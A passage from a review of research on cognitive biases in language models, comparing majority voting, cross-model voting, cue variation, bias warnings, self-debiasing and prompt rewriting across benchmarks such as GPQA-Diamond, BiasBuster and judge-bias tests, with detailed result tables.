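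| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | open | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | open | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | open | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The index also rose on all five sets for the larger model, including from 0.609 to 0.744 on GPQA-Diamond. Four of the ten increases could each be due to chance, so the main evidence is that the index rose in all ten cases. The rise could also occur because a reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those it still misses may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left, by a median of 0.124.

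Position bias is another possible explanation for the multiple-choice results. According to Althoubi, Ding found in 2026 that shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement was on a position in the list rather than on an answer. The data came from students' coursework, and the exact model versions weren't recorded. Buchanan and Foster found that position bias grew in several small models when the same weights reasoned first. This counts against Althoubi's argument that position bias can't differ between the two modes because it is a property of the weights and the prompt. Position bias may therefore explain part of the increase on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but it can't explain the increase on the mathematics questions, which have no options.

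Greater agreement among errors made voting only slightly less useful overall. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right too, so the spread of errors matters only on questions the model mostly gets wrong. Reasoning cut the share of such questions by a factor of 2.7, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the five sets and both model sizes, which roughly offset the effect of the greater agreement.

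On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the smaller Qwen3's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on. The first gain is three times as large, but in both cases voting removed just under a third of the errors.

Reasoning may still make voting less effective on hard questions. When some samples were right but fewer than half, voting picked the right answer 13.0% of the time with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap, 20.1% against 14.9%. Across all eight configurations, the difference was not statistically reliable (*p* = .10), partly because so few questions fell into this group for reasoning models.

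Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

### When the most common answer is wrong

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answer each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at least 64 times. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

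Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Losses were more common than gains but usually smaller. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 15 percentage points on a question the model answers correctly 15% of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one it answers correctly 40% of the time, if its errors are spread across the other options. The high rate of harm also reflects how weak the two models are on this test, where guessing would score 25%. A stronger model's most common answer is wrong on fewer questions.

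Trusting the vote only when the samples agree is a weak safeguard. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna tried accepting the majority answer of eight samples if at least 75% agreed and voting over 64 otherwise. This saved computation but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.8% against 36.9% for Qwen. Althoubi suggests that agreement fails as a signal because reasoning concentrates errors. That can't be the full explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

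Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested a simpler explanation. A model may have a stable preference for one wrong answer to a question, such as a 50% chance of choosing it, so independent samples will often agree on that answer. The researchers estimated the preferences for each question from separate batches of answers and used them to simulate independent votes. They then divided the average agreement in simulated votes that went wrong by the average agreement in real votes that went wrong. A ratio of 1 means that stable preferences can account for all the agreement in those real votes.

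The ratio was close to 1 for all five open models tested, from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 lines, on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, so some of its agreement must have another explanation, possibly that its preferences varied from batch to batch. The GPT-4.1 answers were also collected differently, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

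Voting over many samples would not cancel a cognitive bias if the cue gave the model a stable preference for one answer. More samples would give a more precise estimate of that preference but would not change it.

### Voting across different models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a vote among them could cancel errors that repeated samples from one model share. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, stresses that the crowd members' errors must be only weakly correlated, and that a wide spread of estimates is not enough. For example, five estimates may differ widely and all be too high.

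*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer about 14% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option, out of three, 87% of the time on average.

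Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but in their results the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Someone who doesn't know which model is best could therefore reasonably prefer the vote to a model picked at random. Using the best model alone would do about six percentage points better than the vote.

Different models often make the same errors on other subjects too. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. There is similar evidence for biasing cues. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight model judges material that included an earlier score. Seven gave lower scores than they did without it, though by very different amounts. The accompanying text also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the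 earlier score. But a panel of these judges would have kept most of the shift, since nearly all moved in the same direction.

### Tests on the biases themselves

Most of these studies measure accuracy on exam questions. A direct test would check whether voting over many samples of control and treatment prompts makes the gap between them smaller than it is for single answers. Published tests of this kind on a cognitive-bias benchmark are hard to find. The nearest is *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which asked models for five weighted estimates in a single reply and averaged them. The five are not independent samples, because earlier estimates can influence later ones.

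The effect on anchoring depended on the model. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt said they came from a random-number generator. On Jhang's index, 0 means the anchors had no effect and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the anchors. Asking for five estimates lowered the average index from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Jhang did not test either change for statistical significance.

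Jhang also preregistered 45 tests covering several biases and five model configurations. Only one effect reliably exceeded the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it made answers worse. After reading that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have put the event's probability near 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answers 10.7 percentage points further away. Asking for five estimates had no confirmed effect on conjunction errors or on the pull of a default option.

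A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them to average the estimates. Asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. These results come from a single-author preprint, and none of them shows what a vote over separate samples would do.

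### Varying the cue between samples

Voting can reduce a bias if the prompts don't all contain the same cue. Half of them could show the options in one order and half in the other, or half could describe an outcome as a gain and half as a loss. The biases then favor opposite answers and partly cancel.

Let α be Buchanan and Foster's measure of position bias, and let *v* be the log-odds of choosing portfolio X over another on merit alone. The log-odds of choosing X are *v* + α when it comes first and *v* − α when it comes second. The average of these log-odds is *v*, so the position bias cancels exactly.

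Counting votes cancels the position bias less completely, because it averages probabilities instead of log-odds. If *v* = 0.5, an unbiased model would choose X 62% of the time. With α = 2.63, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, the model chooses X about 96% of the time when X comes first and 11% when X comes second. Position decides most of the individual votes, and X's combined share is only 53%, so a small sample can easily give the wrong winner. With α = 0.17, the figure without reasoning, the combined share stays at 62%.

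Because the program puts both wordings to the model and combines the answers, the result can't depend on which wording the user starts with. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), GPT-3, a much older model, chose a gamble with people's lives over a certain outcome 45.4% of the time when the options described people being saved and 74.1% when they described people dying. Equal numbers of samples from each wording would give about 60%, so a majority vote would favor the gamble. But that figure is only the midpoint between two biased answers, and the experiment doesn't show that a neutral description would produce it.

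Averaging answers given with a high and a low anchor cancels the bias only if both anchors shift the estimate by the same amount, which can't be taken for granted. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports a question on which GPT-4's average estimate was 10.00 without an anchor, 13.52 with one anchor and 8.73 with another. The mean of the two anchored estimates is about 11.1, which removes most of the first anchor's error (3.52) but is hardly better than using the second anchor alone (1.27). Showing GPT-4 both anchors in one prompt, which is a different method, gave 10.07. This single question shows only that the two shifts can be unequal.

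Varying the cue also requires knowing what the cue is. Option order is easy to vary because a program can shuffle any list without knowing which position the model favours. A stray number or slanted phrase in a long document is much harder, since someone first has to notice it and decide that it is irrelevant. Choosing a counterweight is also a problem, because in the advertising-budget question, the number that balances an anchor of 87% depends on what the model would have answered without an anchor, which is what the method is meant to find.

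## Does warning a model about a bias help?

Warning a model about a bias only adds a sentence or two to one prompt, while voting takes many samples and varying the cue takes several prompts. A warning might work because a model's training text includes a great deal about cognitive biases, and a reminder could lead the model to apply that knowledge. But there is some reason to doubt this, since according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, anchoring and framing effects persist in people who know about the bias, have expertise and have an incentive to be accurate.

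### Four kinds of instruction

Researchers have tested at least four different instructions as warnings. The table shows each one applied to the advertising-budget question, in which the irrelevant number is 87%.

| Instruction | Example | What the user has to know in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General call for care | "Be as objective as possible." | Nothing about the bias |
| Naming the bias | "Beware of anchoring." | Which bias is likely to affect the answer |
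| Ignoring a specific cue | "Ignore the 87% in the question." | Where the cue is, and that it is irrelevant |
| Asking about other people | "Answer as most people would." | Whether other people's answers are less biased |

Telling the model to ignore a specific cue helps it most, but a user who has found the irrelevant number can often just delete it. The instruction is mainly useful when the cue has to stay, for example because a program assembles the prompt. The question about other people comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers ask workers to predict which label most other workers would choose. This question is a doubtful remedy for biases that most people share.

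Many prompts mix these instructions, which makes it hard to tell which part had an effect.

### Reminders on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two of these instructions on the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An "awareness reminder" named the bias, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." A "social projection" prompt asked the model to answer as it believed most people would. The models judged which of two answers to a question was more coherent. Answers from 16 models to 50 questions gave 6,000 pairs, and the judge saw each pair twice, with the biasing cue changed.

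The table gives the results for five of the six biases. The first three rows show the percentage of pairs in which the judge followed the cue both times, which would be 25% if it chose at random. The order row shows the percentage in which the judge chose the same position both times, which would be 50% at random. The length row shows how often the judge chose the longer answer, in percentage points above 50%.

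| What the judge favours | GPT-3.5, no instruction | GPT-3.5, reminder | GPT-3.5, social projection | GPT-4, no instruction | GPT-4, reminder | GPT-4, social projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer that most people supposedly prefer | 52.4% | 26.0% | 95.5% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 25.5% |
| The answer labelled as its own | 7.6% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| The answer with an irrelevant remark about its source | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
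| A position in the list | 24.2% | 23.6% | 25.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| The longer answer | +9.6 | +11.9 | +9.6 | +3.1 | −1.1 | +2.4 |

A model shows the sixth bias, compassion fade, if it judges answers differently when they carry real model names instead of invented ones. The reminder reduced this bias slightly in GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference in GPT-4.

The reminder clearly helped with only one bias, the bandwagon effect (following a supposed majority). It halved the effect in GPT-3.5 and cut it by a third in GPT-4. It also did better than asking the judge to give its reasons, which left the scores at 36.8% for GPT-3.5 and 16.5% for GPT-4. Sumita and colleagues conclude that the reminder worked on five of the six biases in GPT-3.5, including order bias. But the order bias score fell by only 0.6 percentage points, and they give no margins of error.

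The reminder left GPT-4's total order bias almost unchanged but shifted it further towards the second answer. Without the reminder, GPT-4 chose the second position both times in 9.0% of pairs and the first position in 6.2%. With the reminder, the figures were 11.0% and 4.3%, so the gap more than doubled.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a statement that one system likes apples and oranges, rarely swayed either model's choice, but they disrupted GPT-3.5's answers, only 71.3% of which followed the required format. The reminder raised that share to 87.3%, while social projection lowered it to 47.2%.

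For social projection, the prompt stated that, say, 80% of people preferred one answer, and then asked how most people would answer. Following the stated majority is the correct response to that question, so the 95.5% score no longer measures a bias. This instruction is therefore unsuitable wherever the biasing cue is a claim about other people.

### Telling a model to ignore an anchor

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tested five remedies for anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took 12 questions from a prediction game in which players forecast everyday events. One was to predict the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on a Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, followed by a prediction from either "Tom" (60°F) or "Sally" (76°F). They asked each version 30 times.

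Four of the remedies changed the instructions. One was chain of thought. Another, "thoughts of principle", was an instruction to write down general principles before answering. Reflection was an instruction for the model to review and correct its own reasoning. The "ignore" prompt included a statement that the hints contained an expert's answer and an instruction to ignore that answer.

For each remedy, Lou and Sun tested whether the low and high predictions still led to different answers. With GPT-4o, the answers differed significantly on all 12 questions under all four remedies (largest *p* = .0011). With GPT-4, 47 of the 48 differences were significant. The exception was one question under the "thoughts of principle" remedy (*p* = .056), where the gap between the answers was still 64% of the gap between the predictions.

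These tests show that the anchors still had an effect, but not whether a remedy reduced it. The published differences for each question give a better idea of that. The table uses them to calculate an anchoring index like that of Huang and colleagues (the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors), averaged over the 12 questions.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
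| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Thoughts of principle | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four helped noticeably. On the Ottawa question, GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart without any instruction and 15.6 degrees apart with an instruction to ignore the prediction. Treating the prediction as a useful hint might be reasonable only when the user hasn't told the model to ignore it.

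The "ignore" prompt was a flawed test, however, because it also had the model state its principles and kept a line requesting a guess "based on the provided information", which included the prediction.

The fifth remedy was to put both predictions in one prompt. Lou and Sun tried it only on GPT-4 and did not test whether its effect was statistically significant. On eight questions, the two predictions moved the answer in opposite directions, and the combined prompt gave nearly the same answer as no prediction (68.5 against 68.0 degrees for Ottawa). On the other four, both predictions moved the answer in the same direction, and the error remained. For example, one answer was 16 without a prediction, 19.5 with one prediction, 22.8 with the other, and 22 with both. On all 12 questions, the combined prompt's answer was fairly close to the midpoint of the two anchored answers, so GPT-4 seems to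 have averaged the anchors rather than ignored them.

Both models are now obsolete, but a newer test on GPT-4.1 also gives little support to warnings about anchors in numerical judgements. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, from August 2026, the model graded a summary on a scale from 0 to 5. Its average grade was 4.25 normally and 3.82 when the prompt described the summary as a revision and included an earlier, low score, a drop of 0.43. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores and all other information about revisions raised both averages, to 4.50 and 4.04, but did not reduce the drop, which was now 0.46.

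Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave higher grades when the earlier score was higher, but with it the grade hardly depended on whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Including the revision details still lowered the grade, even with the warning. The experiment used a single summary, so the result may not generalise.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to choose a category. The model sorted 219 marketing messages by whether they complied with a set of rules, and some prompts included a wrong label from an earlier check. Without the warning, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether the label was there or not. The warning removed an estimated loss of 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.7), but it also slightly lowered accuracy on prompts without a label.

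*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that warnings had a partial effect, in simulated price negotiations between two models. A seller that used anchoring got a better deal at the buyer's expense, and warning the buyer about the tactic moved the outcome part of the way back towards that of an ordinary negotiation. The warning significantly helped two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ, to limit their losses as buyers, though QwQ also limited its losses without it.

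### Detailed warnings for model judges

The broadest recent test is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which covered seven biases, with 500 questions each, using Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges. It compared warnings with self-debiasing. Each warning was a full paragraph that named the bias, described it and told the judge what to disregard. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, looks for signs of bias in it and then decides again. The study did not test the two methods combined.

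The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to avoid bias and be as objective as possible. The comparison therefore measures what a detailed warning adds to that general instruction. It cannot show whether the general instruction itself helps, because every judge received it.

The table shows the change from the ordinary prompt in percentage points, measured by consistency rate for position bias and by accuracy for the other biases.

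| What the judge favours | Warning, Claude | Warning, gpt-oss | Warning, Gemma | Self-debiasing, Claude | Self-debiasing, gpt-oss | Self-debiasing, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic citations | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 | +5.6 | +11.2 | +14.6 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| The supposed majority view | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +6.0 |
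| Positive tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| A position in the list | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| Longer answers | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +4.6 | +0.8 | +15.2 |
| Professional formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.4 |

The warning improved 13 of the 21 results, worsened seven and left one unchanged. The average gain was 3.4 points, but two-thirds of that came from the citation bias. On the other six biases, the average gain was only 1.3 points. Many of the changes could be due to chance, since one percentage point is five questions. Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 results, by 4.6 points on average.

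The large gain on citations may partly reflect how Yin and colleagues built the test. They had another model add invented citations to wrong answers and rewrite the correct ones in a casual style. In one example, the wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if people charge them past 100%. The warning told the judge that fake citations do not make an answer more correct and that a casual answer may still be right. Since only wrong answers had citations, a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer that had one. The experiment included no correct answers with genuine citations, so it could not detect whether the warning made judges too suspicious of evidence.

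With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 citation questions wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these and self-debiasing corrected 28. When reviewing its verdict, Claude often recognised that the citation was fake but still classified the verdict as unbiased. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but kept the answer that repeated the paper's claim, saying it addressed the question more directly.

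Naming the bias also mattered during self-debiasing. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, the average gain over the seven biases was 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 when the request named the bias. The general request worked as well as the specific one for position and tone, but for length the gain was only 0.8 points instead of 4.6. Given the results for length and citations, Yin and colleagues are generous in considering the general version nearly as effective.

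In the grading test on GPT-4.1, the warning increased total token use by 6.2%. Self-debiasing needs two more model calls per judgement, one to write the critique and one to decide again. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost and delay but do not measure them separately.

### Warnings written by another model

Someone who doesn't know which bias to expect could have a model look for it. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models from before mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers added a sentence favouring the wrong answer to 937 yes/no questions. In different versions, the user believed that answer, had read it in a recent news article or reported that everyone else gave it. QwQ classified the bias in each prompt and wrote a warning, which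 the researchers placed directly after the biased text.

Average accuracy rose for all five models. The remedy was least effective when the user stated a personal belief. QwQ was also worst at classifying this cue. It scored 0.12 for the user's belief, 0.91 for the news article and 1.00 for the majority, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding a bias and avoiding false alarms. It often classified prompts with the user's belief as unbiased, even though this cue lowered accuracy the most.

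With the warnings, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 answered more accurately than they had without any biasing sentence. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues attribute this to more reflective reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the suggested answer was always wrong and the only alternative was right, so a warning against the suggestion gave away the answer. A fairer test would also include correct suggestions and check whether the warning leads models to reject them.

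### Why warnings work on some biases and not others

To correct for a bias, a model has to recognise the cue and adjust its judgement in the right direction by the right amount. The bandwagon effect is an easy case. The claim that 80% of people prefer an answer is a separate sentence, so a model acting as judge can readily identify it. The right correction is to disregard the claim, and because the model only has to choose between two answers, it doesn't need to calculate exactly how far the claim has shifted its judgement.

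Position bias is harder to correct with a warning because no sentence in the prompt contains the cue, and the right correction depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues warn the judge about a tendency to favour the first answer, which is the wrong advice for a judge that favours the second, as GPT-4 did in tests by Sumita and colleagues. This could explain why Claude became less consistent, but Yin and colleagues do not report which position it favoured. In *CogBias*, a warning that order is irrelevant greatly reduced the preference for the first option, although similar prompts lowered accuracy on judgement tasks.

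With anchoring, the main problem is knowing how much to correct. In the fjord example, a warning may lead the model to lower its anchored estimate of 1,700, but the model doesn't know that it would have answered 1,300 without the anchor. If it subtracts 200, half the bias remains, and if it subtracts 700, it ends up 300 too low. Telling the model to ignore the anchor doesn't solve this, because the number is still in the prompt. When a model chooses between categories, a partial correction can be enough to restore the choice it would have made without the bias. That may be why the same warning helped GPT-4.1 with compliance categories but not with grades.

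These three requirements don't explain every failure. The warning Gemma received about length described a visible cue and the right response to it, yet accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.4%. The questions were mathematics problems, and knowing that a longer solution isn't necessarily better doesn't show which solution is correct. The judge still had to check the calculations, but the prompt let it output only its choice. Self-debiasing, which asked for written step-by-step analysis, raised Gemma's accuracy to 91.6%. Some of that gain may have come from reworking the problem rather than from attention to bias. But reworking can't explain all of it if Gemma resembles Claude, which gained much more on these questions when the review named the bias.

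## Can a model remove the biasing material from the question before answering?

Prompt rewriting removes the biasing cue before the model answers. One call to a model rewrites the question, and a second call answers the new version without seeing the original. A warning, by contrast, leaves the cue in the prompt, so the model still has to work out how far to correct for it.

Suppose a bank employee asks a model how much to lend a bakery that earns $60,000 a year, has no debts and wants an oven costing $18,000. The employee also mentions that the previous customer, a builder, borrowed $90,000, which is irrelevant to the bakery but could anchor the model's estimate. One call to the model can rewrite the question without the builder, and a second call can then base its estimate on the bakery alone. For this to work, the first call has to identify the builder's loan as irrelevant and the price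 of the oven as relevant.

Users can also remove the biasing material themselves. Knipper and colleagues advise replacing "Do I need more than X of Y?" with "How much Y should I get?", which removes the number.

The model has to answer the rewritten question in a new conversation, because otherwise the original question is still in its input. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewriting within the same conversation can help, but that the model can't fully disregard what it has already read. Letting the model send the rewritten question to a new copy of itself worked much better. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), a benchmark for social bias, also uses a new conversation for the rewritten question.

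### The BiasBuster tests

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, introduced this kind of rewriting under the name "self-help". Their test collection, BiasBuster, contains 13,465 prompts about university admissions and covers five biases:

- Framing (3,000 prompts): the question asks whether the model would admit a student, asks whether it would reject the student, or uses neutral wording.
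- Group attribution (3,000 prompts): the model judges whether a student is good at maths, and only the student's stated gender changes. This is a social stereotype, included here because it tests rewriting.
- Status-quo bias and primacy bias (2,016 prompts): a professor chooses one of four students. In half the prompts, the professor has already worked with one of them. The other half test primacy bias, a position bias towards options near the top of the list.
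- Anchoring (5,449 prompts): the model decides on a series of students, and the question is whether its earlier decisions influence later ones. This is broader than the pull of an irrelevant number.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. They compared self-help with a one-line warning to be mindful of cognitive bias and with two kinds of worked example. A contrastive prompt contained one example of either correct or incorrect behaviour, and a counterfactual prompt contained one of each.

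The table gives the results for framing and gender in percentage points. The framing rows show the share of students admitted under the "admit" wording minus the share under the "reject" wording. The gender rows show the share of women judged good at maths minus the share of men. A dagger marks results where the model gave at least 99% of students the same answer, so a small difference there is not evidence of fairness.

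| Bias and model | No intervention | Warning | Contrastive example | Counterfactual examples | Self-help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing, GPT-3.5 | +16.5 | +3.5 | +9.5 | +3.0 | −8.0 |
| Framing, GPT-4 | −40.5 | −47.0 | −41.0 | −57.0 | −1.0 |
| Framing, Llama 2 13B | −6.0 | +1.0 | −56.8 | −27.0 | +4.4 |
| Framing, Llama 2 7B | +0.2† | −5.8 | −0.4† | +54.2 | +6.7 |
| Gender, GPT-3.5 | +8.5 | +15.5 | +0.5† | 0.0† | +15.0 |
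| Gender, GPT-4 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Gender, Llama 2 13B | −0.3† | −0.8† | −18.6 | +9.7 | +1.6 |
| Gender, Llama 2 7B | −32.1 | +0.1† | 0.0† | +51.3 | +0.4 |

Self-help did best on GPT-4's framing effect. Without it, GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether it would admit them and 78.0% when asked whether it would reject them. After rewriting the questions, it admitted 27.0% and 28.0%. In a rewrite that Echterhoff and colleagues published, GPT-4 replaced "Will you admit this student?" with "What is your decision for this applicant?" If it rewrites the "reject" question the same way, the two prompts become nearly identical and the answers should agree. Rewriting made GPT-4 more consistent, but the results don't show that 27% is the right share to admit.

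With the rewritten prompts, the gender gap for Llama 2 7B almost disappeared because the model rejected nearly everyone. It judged only 7.7% of women and 7.3% of men good at maths, down from 25.7% and 57.8%. Echterhoff and colleagues report that the Llama models failed to remove gender from these prompts, so the result is less impressive than the smaller gap suggests.

Worked examples were the least reliable intervention. With a contrastive example, Llama 2 13B admitted 43.2% of students under one wording and 100% under the other. Echterhoff and colleagues attribute this gap to the large amount of text an example adds to the prompt.

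Rewriting the question couldn't work in the anchoring test, because the bias comes from the model's own earlier decisions. Instead, the model saw all the students together with its decisions and could change any that might be biased. This is revision of a finished answer, which gave the most consistent gains in *Debias It Yourself* (2026). GPT-3.5 changed 5.2% of its decisions and GPT-4 changed 17.5%. The smaller and larger Llama models changed 39.9% and 52.1%, high rates that suggest instability more than correction.

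The anchoring score is hard to interpret. Echterhoff and colleagues showed models the same students in different orders. With their normalisation, the score is the average of |*r*ᵢ − *r*|, where *r*ᵢ is the admission rate for student *i* and *r* is the overall rate. They treat a higher score as better. If order had no influence and the model admitted 30% of students, the score would be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. But a model that admitted everyone, also regardless of order, would score zero. Revision left GPT-3.5 at 0.362, raised GPT-4 from 0.250 to 0.283 and Llama 2 7B from 0.079 to 0.106, and lowered Llama 2 13B from 0.200 to 0.120. The warning raised the scores of Llama 2 7B (to 0.244) and 13B (to 0.317) and lowered those of GPT-3.5 (to 0.200) and GPT-4 (to 0.105).

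### Checking before rewriting

Self-help rewrites every prompt once, whether or not it contains a bias. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, added a check and a loop:

1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether any of them may contain a cognitive bias. If none does, it answers the prompt as it stands.
2. If it finds a bias, it works out which kind and gives its reasons.
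3. It rewrites the prompt in light of that analysis, keeping the task, and returns to step 1.

They tested this on three sets of two-choice questions. The finance questions ask whether a sentence from a meeting of the US central bank's policy committee leans towards tighter or looser monetary policy. The healthcare questions are yes/no research questions drawn from biomedical abstracts, and the legal questions concern citizenship and licences. They inserted up to three cues, all favouring the wrong answer: a claim that 70% of the questions have that answer (which they call availability bias), a claim that most people choose it (bandwagon bias), and a threat of severe punishment for wrongly choosing the other option (loss aversion).

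The table shows the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 500 questions per setting. The rows for one bias average the results for the three cues, each used separately.

| Field | Biases in the prompt | No intervention | Chain of thought | Warning | Self-help | Iterative method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | none | 100.0% | 85.0% | 97.4% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Finance | one | 86.8% | 77.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 89.0% |
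| Finance | several | 73.8% | 79.2% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Healthcare | none | 97.4% | 82.8% | 92.0% | 59.2% | 94.4% |
| Healthcare | one | 64.9% | 31.2% | 58.6% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Healthcare | several | 5.8% | 50.0% | 30.2% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| Legal | none | 94.2% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 66.0% | 95.4% |
| Legal | one | 51.1% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 87.6% |
| Legal | several | 2.0% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 84.0% | 88.6% |

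If a model deleted every cue perfectly, its accuracy would return to the level for clean prompts with no intervention, which was 97.4% in healthcare. The iterative method reached 92.9% there with one cue and 88.4% with several. No other intervention came as close overall. A debate between three copies of the model scored 3.0% on healthcare questions with several cues, slightly worse than no intervention.

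A single self-help rewrite was often enough with a stronger model. On healthcare questions with one cue, GPT-4o averaged 90.0% accuracy with self-help and 90.3% with the iterative method, based on 100 questions per setting. With several cues, it averaged 77% with self-help and 88% with the iterative method. Self-help was much less reliable with GPT-3.5. On legal questions with several cues, it lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.4%, while the iterative method raised it to 78.4%.

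Lyu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using GPT-3.5. On healthcare questions with several cues, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 35.0% without the check for bias, but only to 70.6% without the analysis of which bias was present. With a single cue, removing the analysis lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points. But removing the check also removed the repetition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of trying again.

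The cues always favoured the wrong answer, as in the tests by Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues, so deleting them could only help. Two of the cues would also matter to a careful reader who believed them. If 70% of the answers really were "yes", by Bayes' rule a reader should answer "no" only when the evidence in the question alone makes "no" more than 70% likely. Someone facing severe punishment for one kind of mistake and none for the other has a reason to choose the answer that carries no risk of punishment, which may be why GPT-4o's accuracy on healthcare questions fell to 4% under that threat.

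Most tests of the method so far come from its designers, in a preprint. The preprint's November 2025 revision, *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making*, measures bias scores instead of accuracy and again ranks the method first.

### What the rewriter gets wrong

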